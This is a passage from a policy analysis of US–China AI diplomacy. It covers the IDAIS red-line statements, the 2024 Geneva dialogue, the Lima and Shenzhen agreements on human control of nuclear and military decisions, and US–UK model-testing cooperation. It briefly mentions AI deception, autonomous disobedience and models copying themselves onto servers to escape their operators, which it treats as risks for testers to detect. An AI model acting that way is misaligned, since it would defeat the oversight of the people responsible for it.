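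### What became of the demands

ITU names the Ditchley and Beijing statements among those that informed official negotiations. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed in November 2023, has similar wording to the IDAIS statements on misuse and loss of control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the declaration alongside them. But the Ditchley statement was published on the eve of the Bletchley summit, when diplomats would have had little time to change their text. The wording may be similar because both groups had been reading the same research.

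Chinese institutions have since used language close to the red lines. TC260, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, has identified deception and autonomous disobedience as risks and warned that self-improving AI might exceed human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026, Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of the risk but doubts that he meant by it what safety researchers do. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

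The phrase "public good" can mislead because the scientists and the Chinese government apply it to different things. In Venice, the scientists called AI safety a global public good, which is an argument for sharing safety research. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI itself a public good, and so supports sharing the technology. An American official could accept the scientists' version and still want to keep advanced chips out of China.

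The developers' company policies also influenced the scientists. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's capabilities, six weeks before the Ditchley meeting. The Venice signatories wrote that their own proposal built on such policies.

There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, later joined the voluntary pledges that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. That does not show that signing the red lines led to the pledges. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement before the laboratory published its framework, but Concordia AI compares the framework to those of frontier developers around the world, which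 could equally have been the model. By July 2025, twenty-two Chinese companies had joined a separate set of safety commitments, which cover matters such as safety teams and testing but do not define the extreme risks.

IDAIS's own account of its first four meetings mentions no government or developer that has adopted the one-third spending rule. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious AI security incidents. Their letter was not an IDAIS statement, but two years earlier the Venice signatories had also asked for an international body and incident reporting.

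### What rivals can safely discuss

Scientists who want tests for red lines eventually have to discuss how the tests work, and some of that knowledge is dangerous or commercially valuable. IAPS uses "proliferation" for spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and "unintended capabilities disclosure" for revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's systems are. Either can happen without the other. A scientist who explains a training technique may give away a method without revealing how good the country's best model is, while one who mentions that a laboratory has begun testing for a dangerous ability suggests that its models might have it, even if no method is shared.

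American and Chinese researchers could discuss how to test whether a model can copy itself onto a server outside its developer's control, comparing ways to simulate the outside world safely and to account for later improvements to the model. Each country gains if the other catches such a model before releasing it, and it is hard to see how either could use a model's ability to escape its operators against the other. IAPS therefore counts this as a lower-risk topic. But methods for getting a model to act independently can also help people build better AI agents, and testers who describe a problem that arises only in very capable models reveal that they have such a model. Discussing only published experiments would avoid most of these risks.

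To test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know the most it can do, so they draw the ability out with special prompts or extra training. A full description of the test is therefore close to a set of instructions for making the model dangerous. Sharing the results would also show the other delegation how capable an unreleased model is. The researchers could still discuss who should run such tests, how much access testers need and how to keep them independent, as long as nobody shares the prompts or the scores.

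Safety research is also hard to separate from commercial research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. The model becomes easier to steer, which makes it both safer and more useful to customers. A company would not want to share improvements to the method with any competitor, foreign or domestic. IAPS sees less of a problem with research on detecting unusual behavior in AI systems (anomaly detection) and on how AI systems interact.

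An agenda alone can reveal sensitive information. If the Americans keep returning to AI-designed pathogens, the Chinese may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American laboratory has seen something alarming. The one-year forecast from the London meeting can prompt similar guesses, though the signatories may have relied entirely on public evidence.

Secrecy is not always safer, since governments sometimes reveal their capabilities to reassure a rival. It is also unclear whether disclosure makes an AI race more dangerous. IAPS describes one mathematical model in which it does, and a more recent one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chances of winning. IAPS's analysis leaves out espionage, which may be a greater danger than the planned discussions for a scientist who takes a company laptop to a meeting abroad.

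### What 44 documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in what American and Chinese institutions had written for domestic audiences. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed two of the IDAIS statements, so he is not a neutral observer of these dialogues.

In April 2024, the team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. They excluded international declarations and think-tank reports. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them independently rated the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how often they agreed, so it is hard to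 tell how much the ratings depended on who made them.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Poor performance in new conditions; bias; models that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluation; adversarial testing |
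| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are on subjects that are easy to agree on, such as reliability, which no government opposes. The IDAIS scientists' main concerns, such as dangerous capabilities, registration and model evaluation, are in the middle row. There is some concern about self-replication and evasion of human control in the Chinese documents, but far more in the American ones.

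A moderate rating can also hide a large difference. Both countries were interested in chemical dangers, for example, but Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, treated hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model might pass a content test by refusing to answer, yet still greatly help anyone who got around the refusal. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then dropped them from a later draft.

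The sources are also mismatched. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, while the executive branch wrote 161 of the 189 American ones, so the study partly compares Chinese companies with the Biden administration. Siddiqui and colleagues rightly reply that companies influence policy, but Tencent cannot negotiate for the Chinese government. Biden's order also no longer represents US policy, because Trump rescinded it after the team had finished its analysis.

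Even an accurate and current match between the two countries' documents would not show that their governments want to cooperate. Both countries' documents express concern about the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and the study counts this as common ground. But each government may well suspect the other of being the thief, which would be a reason to share less with it. Both governments can also require companies to test their models and still refuse to exchange the results, which would show how capable each country's best models are.

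## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Officials from the United States and China met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI. They announced no agreement and set no date for another meeting.

### The mandate from Woodside

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They revived military contacts and cooperation against the fentanyl trade, and they called for talks on AI. Their governments described the AI talks differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives their purpose as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and improving AI safety. In *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), Biden told reporters that experts would discuss "risk and safety issues". In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings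 and Outcomes Reached* (2023), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the presidents had agreed to "establish government talks on artificial intelligence". He listed this under global governance, next to climate change, and did not mention risk or safety. Given these different accounts, American officials could argue that chip exports were outside the talks' mandate, and Chinese officials could dispute that.

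The AI promise was also vaguer than the other two. The presidents created a working group on drugs and named the military talks that would resume, but neither government announced a lead agency, a date or a list of subjects for the AI talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote that the form and substance of the talks were unclear.

Wang and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met in Bangkok in January 2024 and discussed when to hold the AI talks. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), an official said the talks would probably take place in the spring. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) also gave spring as the date and called the event the first meeting of a "dialogue mechanism", so China apparently expected more than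 one. Sullivan also repeated that Washington would keep restricting advanced technology, which includes the chips that AI runs on. Wang objected to using national security as a reason to hold back other countries' development.

Shortly before Geneva, a senior American official told reporters that the talks would concentrate on the risks of advanced systems and would seek no deliverables, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The official also ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research, and said that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", as CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported. China's foreign ministry announced a broader agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first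 meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include chips.

### Who was in the room

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) and the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated, contain matching lists of participants. Between them, the two governments named only the three people who chaired the meeting.

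| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council (NSC); Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, State Department | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs, Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Offices represented | White House (NSC); State Department; Commerce Department | Foreign ministry; science ministry; industry ministry; planning commission; internet regulator; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |

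Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* notes that Chhabra and Center both specialised in technology policy. That is different from knowing how to test a frontier model. The Commerce Department could have sent people with that knowledge, because it housed the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). But Commerce also runs export controls, and neither government disclosed which part of the department attended. The Energy Department was not on the list of participants. According to Asia Society, its nuclear security agency and laboratories had begun testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, in a top-secret setting, the month before the meeting.

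Yang had a much wider portfolio than either American. CGTN (2024) reported that he briefed the press on Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August 2024, covering subjects that included Taiwan, human rights and China's right to development. The technical experts on his side probably came from the internet regulator, though the industry and science ministries may have sent specialists too. Neither government listed an AI company or a laboratory that tests models as a participant.

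Both delegations could report to their leaders, but it is less clear who could commit a government. Sullivan and Wang had arranged the talks, and each delegation had a short route back to one of them, since Chhabra worked for Sullivan and Wang ran the party's foreign affairs office. But Yang's ministry could not give orders to the regulators sitting beside him. The Americans had little power over the companies that built the models, since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not seek to regulate private use of the technology. In any case, the White House had already said it would neither seek deliverables nor negotiate its technology policy, so there was no agreement to sign, even for an official with the authority to do so.

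Both governments also left out their defence ministries. This was awkward for the Americans, who had told reporters they would raise concerns about China's use of AI in its military and security services. The Chinese officials at the meeting could relay those concerns to Beijing, but the Chinese military had nobody there to answer them.

### Two accounts of one meeting

The governments published separate summaries the next day.

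| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | Build a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role and agree on widely accepted standards |
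| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government reported only its own complaint. The American complaint is hard to assess because, as The Diplomat observed, NSC spokesperson Adrienne Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant. She could have meant military use, surveillance or disinformation. China's complaint is easier to identify because Beijing had objected for years to American limits on exports of advanced chips. On the day of the talks, Biden also announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods, including a quadrupling of the duty on electric vehicles. The tariffs were unrelated to AI safety, but they would have mattered to the Chinese chair, who was responsible for the whole relationship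 with the United States.

According to Project Syndicate, the Americans wanted to discuss specific dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and keep them separate from other disputes. The Chinese, who cared more about the wider relationship, resisted separating AI risks from export controls on chips. Many Chinese experts suspected that the American approach was insincere, or a way to lock China into second place. They saw the dangers as distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

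That suspicion is understandable, since the United States was asking China to be careful with advanced AI while trying to stop China from building it. But the American position is also defensible, because giving China chips in return for discussing AI-assisted terrorism would reward China for protecting itself.

The Chinese delegation also proposed joint research and development projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Neither readout mentions this. If the account is right, China did want a deliverable that the Americans had publicly ruled out days earlier.

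The two sides found only very general common ground. According to the Chinese readout, both recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and both reaffirmed their commitment to what the presidents had agreed. They issued no joint statement. The American official had told reporters to expect an exchange of views that would shape later rounds. By that standard the meeting could have succeeded without a joint statement, but no later round took place.

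### The second round

Officials kept saying they wanted further talks. On 6 June, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington was interested in continuing. China-US Focus suggests that the governments could discuss, for example, how each was trying to align frontier models with human values. This would have been a more technical topic than any in the Geneva readouts.

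Sullivan and Wang discussed the subject again in Beijing at the end of August. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reports that they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". Sullivan was also vague in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), telling reporters that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks".

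A Chinese journalist then asked Sullivan what the administration still hoped to achieve with China before January. Sullivan named progress against drugs, and military communication that Biden could pass on to his successor. He also mentioned Taiwan, the South China Sea and Chinese support for Russia's defence industry as issues to deal with. He did not mention AI. The answer was unscripted and therefore only weak evidence, but it suggests that a second round of AI talks was not among his priorities for the last five months.

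Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November. They reviewed their governments' work on AI risks, according to the White House, and affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had not held a second round of the AI dialogue when Trump took office in January 2025. A research school in Singapore had warned a week after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks (RSIS, 2024). Xiao, writing in September 2026, counts Geneva as the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

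### Were generalists to blame?

Asia Society's claim that the channel lapsed "primarily" because generalists staffed it has some merit. Seth Center's post at the State Department did not survive the change of administration either, while the AI Safety Institute did, under a new name.

But the argument does not fit the Geneva delegations very well. Yang was a generalist, but Chhabra and Center had specialised in technology policy, even if they did not test models themselves. Asia Society's only evidence on the meeting is the two governments' statements from May 2024, which show who attended but cannot show why the talks lapsed months later.

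Yang's role may also have reflected what China wanted more than it caused what went wrong. When China held an AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025, it sent the same four domestic agencies that had gone to Geneva, but the foreign ministry's arms control department chaired it, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That department handles a narrower set of security questions. Unless China changed its practice in between, it chose Yang because the other country was the United States.

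More technical staff would also have had limited work to do, because the White House had ruled out technical collaboration before the meeting. Specialists could usefully have compared published methods for testing models or agreed on what certain terms mean, but they could not have started a joint project.

The governments did not hold a second round in the eight months left under Biden, and the new administration then did not continue the dialogue. Asia Society's explanation is about the second failure, but the change of president is the simplest explanation for it.

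The election calendar partly explains why no second round took place. Six months passed between Woodside and Geneva, and at the same pace a second round would have fallen in mid-November, after Trump had won. Sullivan said in August that the Chinese regarded elections and transitions as sensitive periods, and Beijing had reason to wait to see who would be in charge. But Biden and Xi still reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima, so the calendar did not make all agreement on AI impossible. A one-day meeting of officials in September should have been easier to arrange than a statement by two presidents.

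The dispute over chips was a major reason the Geneva talks were unproductive, but it explains the missing second round less well. Both governments knew they disagreed about export controls when they went to Geneva. In August, Wang urged Sullivan to end what he called the suppression of China's technology, yet agreed at the same meeting to more AI talks. China may have used the phrase "at an appropriate time" to delay the second round until it won a concession on chips. Neither government has said so, and the phrase would have suited Americans who were busy with other things just as well.

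The lack of a deliverable is the explanation that best fits the events of 2024. The Geneva meeting ended without a document to finish, tests to compare or a date to keep, so officials in both capitals could do nothing without missing a deadline. In the fentanyl talks, by contrast, each meeting had unfinished business from the one before. According to the White House, by January 2024 China had warned its chemical companies about trafficking and shut some of them down, and American officials wanted a working group to keep sharing information on cases. Military officials also had specific calls and meetings to arrange.

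A deliverable would have been hard to find, though. The Chinese apparently wanted joint research, which the Americans would not consider, and relief from chip controls, which the Americans would not discuss. The Americans wanted to talk about China's misuse of AI, which was unlikely to produce a joint document. A small technical task, such as comparing how each government tests whether models can help people make biological weapons, might have suited both, but somebody would have had to prepare it before the meeting. Asia Society's point about staffing is strongest here, because people who test models for a living are more likely to think of such a task and to know which parts of it are safe to share.

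## Agreements on human control of nuclear and military decisions, 2024 and 2026

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after their officials had met in Geneva, and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US Treasury secretary announced afterwards that they wanted a human involved in every major military operation. The Geneva delegations had lacked testing specialists and had produced no agreement. The presidents could reach theirs without such specialists because the agreements require little of either government.

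### One sentence in Lima

The Lima agreement is a single sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), in which the two leaders affirm the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in the paragraph on AI. In the next sentence, which is softer, the leaders say their countries should develop AI for other military uses "in a prudent and responsible manner".

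China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains almost the same nuclear sentence, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control. It omits the sentence on other military uses and the American line about addressing the risks of AI systems. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson published a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both. So China accepted the wider language but gave the nuclear sentence more prominence.

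The presidents signed nothing and issued no joint statement. Their governments' matching readouts are a political commitment, not a treaty. Neither readout named an office to carry out the commitment or defined what would violate it. Sullivan told reporters he had no assurance that the Trump administration would stand by the commitment, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

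### How China came to agree

The United States had already made a broader promise on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. It committed to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before a system can proceed. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that this applied to all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States.

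American diplomats then tried to get other countries to agree to the commitment by including it in a February 2023 draft declaration on military AI that any state could endorse. They had removed it by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's top arms control official, explained that many governments had welcomed the sentence but that it might become a "stumbling block" for others. China was apparently among those that objected.

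The Biden administration also hoped to agree with Xi at Woodside that month not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, thought this was the easiest place to start. He told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). Xi did not agree, and the two governments did not set up formal talks on the subject, leaving Sullivan and Wang Yi to keep discussing it.

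Lawfare suggests that the American offer may have been unattractive because the United States had already bound itself, so China would have received nothing new in return for its own promise. Lawfare also mentions "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it.

In May 2024 the United States again asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promises that only humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, the State Department official who made the request, preferred that they do so in a setting with all five recognised nuclear powers, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter said that China had refused only months earlier to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked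 what had changed. Sullivan would not explain, and said only that the two countries had reached the agreement that day and had not had it at Woodside.

Two differences may have made agreement easier in Lima. Xi was agreeing a sentence with one other president, as an equal, rather than adding China's name to a list that the Americans and their allies had started. The sentence also left out the words "informing and executing", so Xi promised less than Washington, London and Paris had. MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the two governments had only to settle the timing and setting of the announcement seems incomplete, because the wording changed too. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had published the same narrow idea that spring, though nobody has shown that either government took it from them.

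### What the decision leaves out

A nuclear decision comes near the end of a long process. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and analysts work out what it is. A leader then chooses from a set of responses, usually planned long before, or decides to wait, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence covers the leader's choice. Either country can use AI for early warning, intelligence analysis and planning without breaking its commitment.

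Suppose a country feeds its satellite and radar data into an AI system that estimates whether an attack is under way. One night the system reports 30 incoming missiles, with a probability of 95 per cent, and predicts that the first will land in 20 minutes. A second model ranks the possible responses. By the time the president is on the phone, six minutes remain to decide. The president has no other information and approves the top-ranked response.

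A human made that decision, so the country fully complied with the Lima sentence. But the president could not know how reliable the warning was. Suppose the system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, then over 100,000 days the system will raise about 100 false alarms and detect one real attack. About 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, whatever probability the screen shows.

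In a crisis, the same alarm is more likely to be real. If the chance of an attack on a given day has risen to one in 100, then 1,000 such days would bring ten real alarms and one false one. A president therefore has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which depends as much on politics as on missiles. That is a good reason to involve a human, although the judgement is very hard to make in six minutes. The 95 per cent figure cannot replace that judgement, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train and check the system mostly on simulations.

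A person can catch a false alarm if they have time, separate evidence and permission to doubt the machine. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, judged a satellite report of American missiles to be false, partly because it showed so few. An officer in his position today could check satellite data against radar data, but this would be much less useful if the same AI model had already processed both.

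Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes a similar point about ordinary military decisions. He told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. The older American, British and French wording deals better with machine advice, since it covers what "informs" a nuclear decision, and an AI warning plainly does. But it requires only human control and involvement, and a government could claim to meet that requirement by having an officer watch the screen and pass on the result.

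### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States on relations with China, described their understanding on military AI in an interview with CNBC. He used the administration's term "SI", short for "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of it:

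- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers any military decision, while the second covers only the start of a major operation. Many warships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched them on, because a person would be too slow. A rule about any military decision might forbid those guns, or might count switching them on as enough human involvement. A rule about major operations would not affect them. It also might not affect a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets, if a general had ordered the wider attack.

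"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the Lima sentence uses, because someone who only receives a report is still involved. Bessent did not say what makes an operation major, which is a problem because the worry is that a minor incident will grow into a war.

This account relies heavily on a Treasury secretary's remarks in a television interview, the best evidence available. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump said only that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*.

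China's account is more general. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the official news agency, Xinhua. The remark could include weapons, but it could equally refer to chatbots, power grids or a future system that escapes its operators. Xi was also saying what the two countries should do, whereas Bessent described something that they had settled. Xi had already used the phrase at the White House two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

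| Wording | Warning and analysis | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Other military action |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitment | Covered where "critical to informing" the decision | Covered, along with carrying it out | Not covered |
| Lima, both governments | Not covered | Covered | Only a promise to develop AI prudently |
| Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Unclear | Covered if it counts as a "major" action | Major operations, and perhaps every decision |
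| Shenzhen, according to Xinhua | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; all AI should stay under human control |

The two accounts of Shenzhen are compatible, since Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described and preferred not to publish it. But if an American diplomat accused China of breaking the understanding, Chinese officials could point out that their government had never announced one.

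### Why presidents can agree without testers

Most AI safety promises require technical work before governments can make them. Before two governments can promise that their companies will not release a model that can help make a biological weapon, someone has to design a test, choose the score that counts as dangerous and get access to the model. A promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons needs no such work because it describes who holds that power, and the two leaders who met in Lima already held it.

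No company controls the launch of American nuclear weapons, so the president can make commitments covering the whole system. Private ownership was therefore not an obstacle either, although it limits what American negotiators can offer on model testing.

The promise also required no change in plans, at least for the United States. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. On its narrow reading, the Shenzhen understanding may not require one either, because a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 already required commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The broad reading, which requires a human in every military decision, would go well beyond that directive and interfere with weapons that both countries want. Liao says the Chinese military hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. The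 narrow reading is therefore more likely.

### What verification would take

According to Lawfare, the verification problems are "so hard" that reaching a shared view on nuclear command might take a long time. The presidents reached one within about a year because they left out verification.

To confirm that a human controls the other side's nuclear weapons, an inspector would need to trace the whole path from the sensors to the launch crews and find every point at which software can act without a person. Watching in peacetime would not be enough, because no missiles fly then, whether or not a machine could launch them. The inspector would also have to establish that the software they examined was the software in use, and that nobody would replace it after they left.

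Even that might not be enough, because a government can build a system with more than one setting. The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the country's leaders. It reportedly stayed dormant until somebody activated it in a crisis, so an inspector on an ordinary day would have found humans in charge. The example also counts against Joe Wang's remark about dictators, because a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has an understandable reason to want some automation.

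Checking that human control is real would be even harder. One way would be to run exercises in which the warning system reports attacks that are not happening, and count how often the officers reject them. If they accept 98 of 100 false warnings, human review adds very little. The two governments could in principle agree on such a test, and compare how much time officers have to decide and whether they can see data that the AI has not processed.

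Neither government is likely to share the test results. An enemy would learn from them which false signals fool the officers, how long a response takes and where a cyberattack would do the most damage. China may have more to lose because its arsenal is much smaller. WFTV cites a Pentagon estimate that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024, compared with thousands each for the United States and Russia. The shared test would also need engineers and officers from both nuclear forces, and the two governments did not even send their defence ministries to Geneva.

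The Shenzhen understanding would be harder to verify than the Lima sentence because nuclear command is a small, centralised system, while AI could be in any drone, ship or headquarters. Inspectors would face the problem Kahl described of telling AI-run drones from ordinary ones. They would also first need to know what "major" means.

Even without verification, each government could usefully publish its own rules on AI in early warning, or state which stages of a decision its promise covers. Governments could still lie, but spies and defectors can expose a specific lie more easily than a vague one. The two sides could also work through crisis scenarios together. Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants governments to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have worked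 through some scenarios, but in private.

### Symbol or first norm?

It is easy to argue that these agreements are symbolic, and that Biden and Xi could agree in Lima because they were restricting nothing. The Lima sentence bans something neither country was about to do, does not cover the uses of AI they are more likely to adopt, and has no means of enforcement. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told WFTV that governments have little incentive to restrict their own capabilities if they do not believe their competitor will do the same.

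History also suggests expecting little. American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Council thinks China is sceptical about arms control partly because it has never been through a similar crisis with a rival. Lawfare likewise expected little formal agreement on military AI without a crisis to force it.

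Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere". He was less worried about an AI launching missiles than about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything". He called the agreement nuclear risk reduction, meaning steps to avoid mistakes, as distinct from arms control, which limits weapons. He also said he was not predicting further steps.

China's earlier reluctance is the best evidence that the sentence has some value. Beijing could have won praise by accepting it at Woodside but held out for another year, so Chinese officials presumably thought that they were giving something up, even if it was only room to manoeuvre. Self-interest also gives the norm some protection, since few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. That protection is much weaker for conventional weapons, because a faster machine may win the battle.

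But governments have made little use of the Lima norm so far. Trump and Xi had a good opportunity to repeat it in Shenzhen. On the day of their meeting, they also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin of Russia, which reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Russia was one of the two countries that Dean had asked to match the American promise on AI. Yet The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no mention of AI in the declaration. The three leaders were willing to repeat a familiar sentence about nuclear war and could easily have added the one from Lima.

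The Lima sentence is still the stronger of the two agreements. It is narrow, but both governments published it in nearly the same words, so officials on either side can quote it to the other. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but officials can quote only Bessent's account of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They could put the understanding in writing then, but they would first have to choose whether it covers "any" decision or "major" operations.

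## Testing institutes that work together: the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests AI models. The two institutes have examined the same models and given the companies their findings before release, which is far more than the American and Chinese delegations attempted in Geneva.

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The British institute is part of the government's technology department. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025, when they became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

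### The memorandum of April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the institutes intended to do:

- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods and infrastructure
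- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- carry out technical research together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information, as far as national laws and contracts allow

The joint test was a good first deliverable because anyone could check whether it had happened. It also didn't require any company's agreement, since the model would already be public.

Ministers did not promise access to unreleased models or give the institutes any say over whether a company could release one. The reference to contracts also meant that a company could give one institute access on condition that it not share what it learned with the other.

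The American institute signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to advise the companies on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partner, so both companies knew from the start that the British would be involved.

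### One model, two sets of tests

The first unreleased model the two institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The model is very old by today's standards, but the institutes described their tests in unusual detail.

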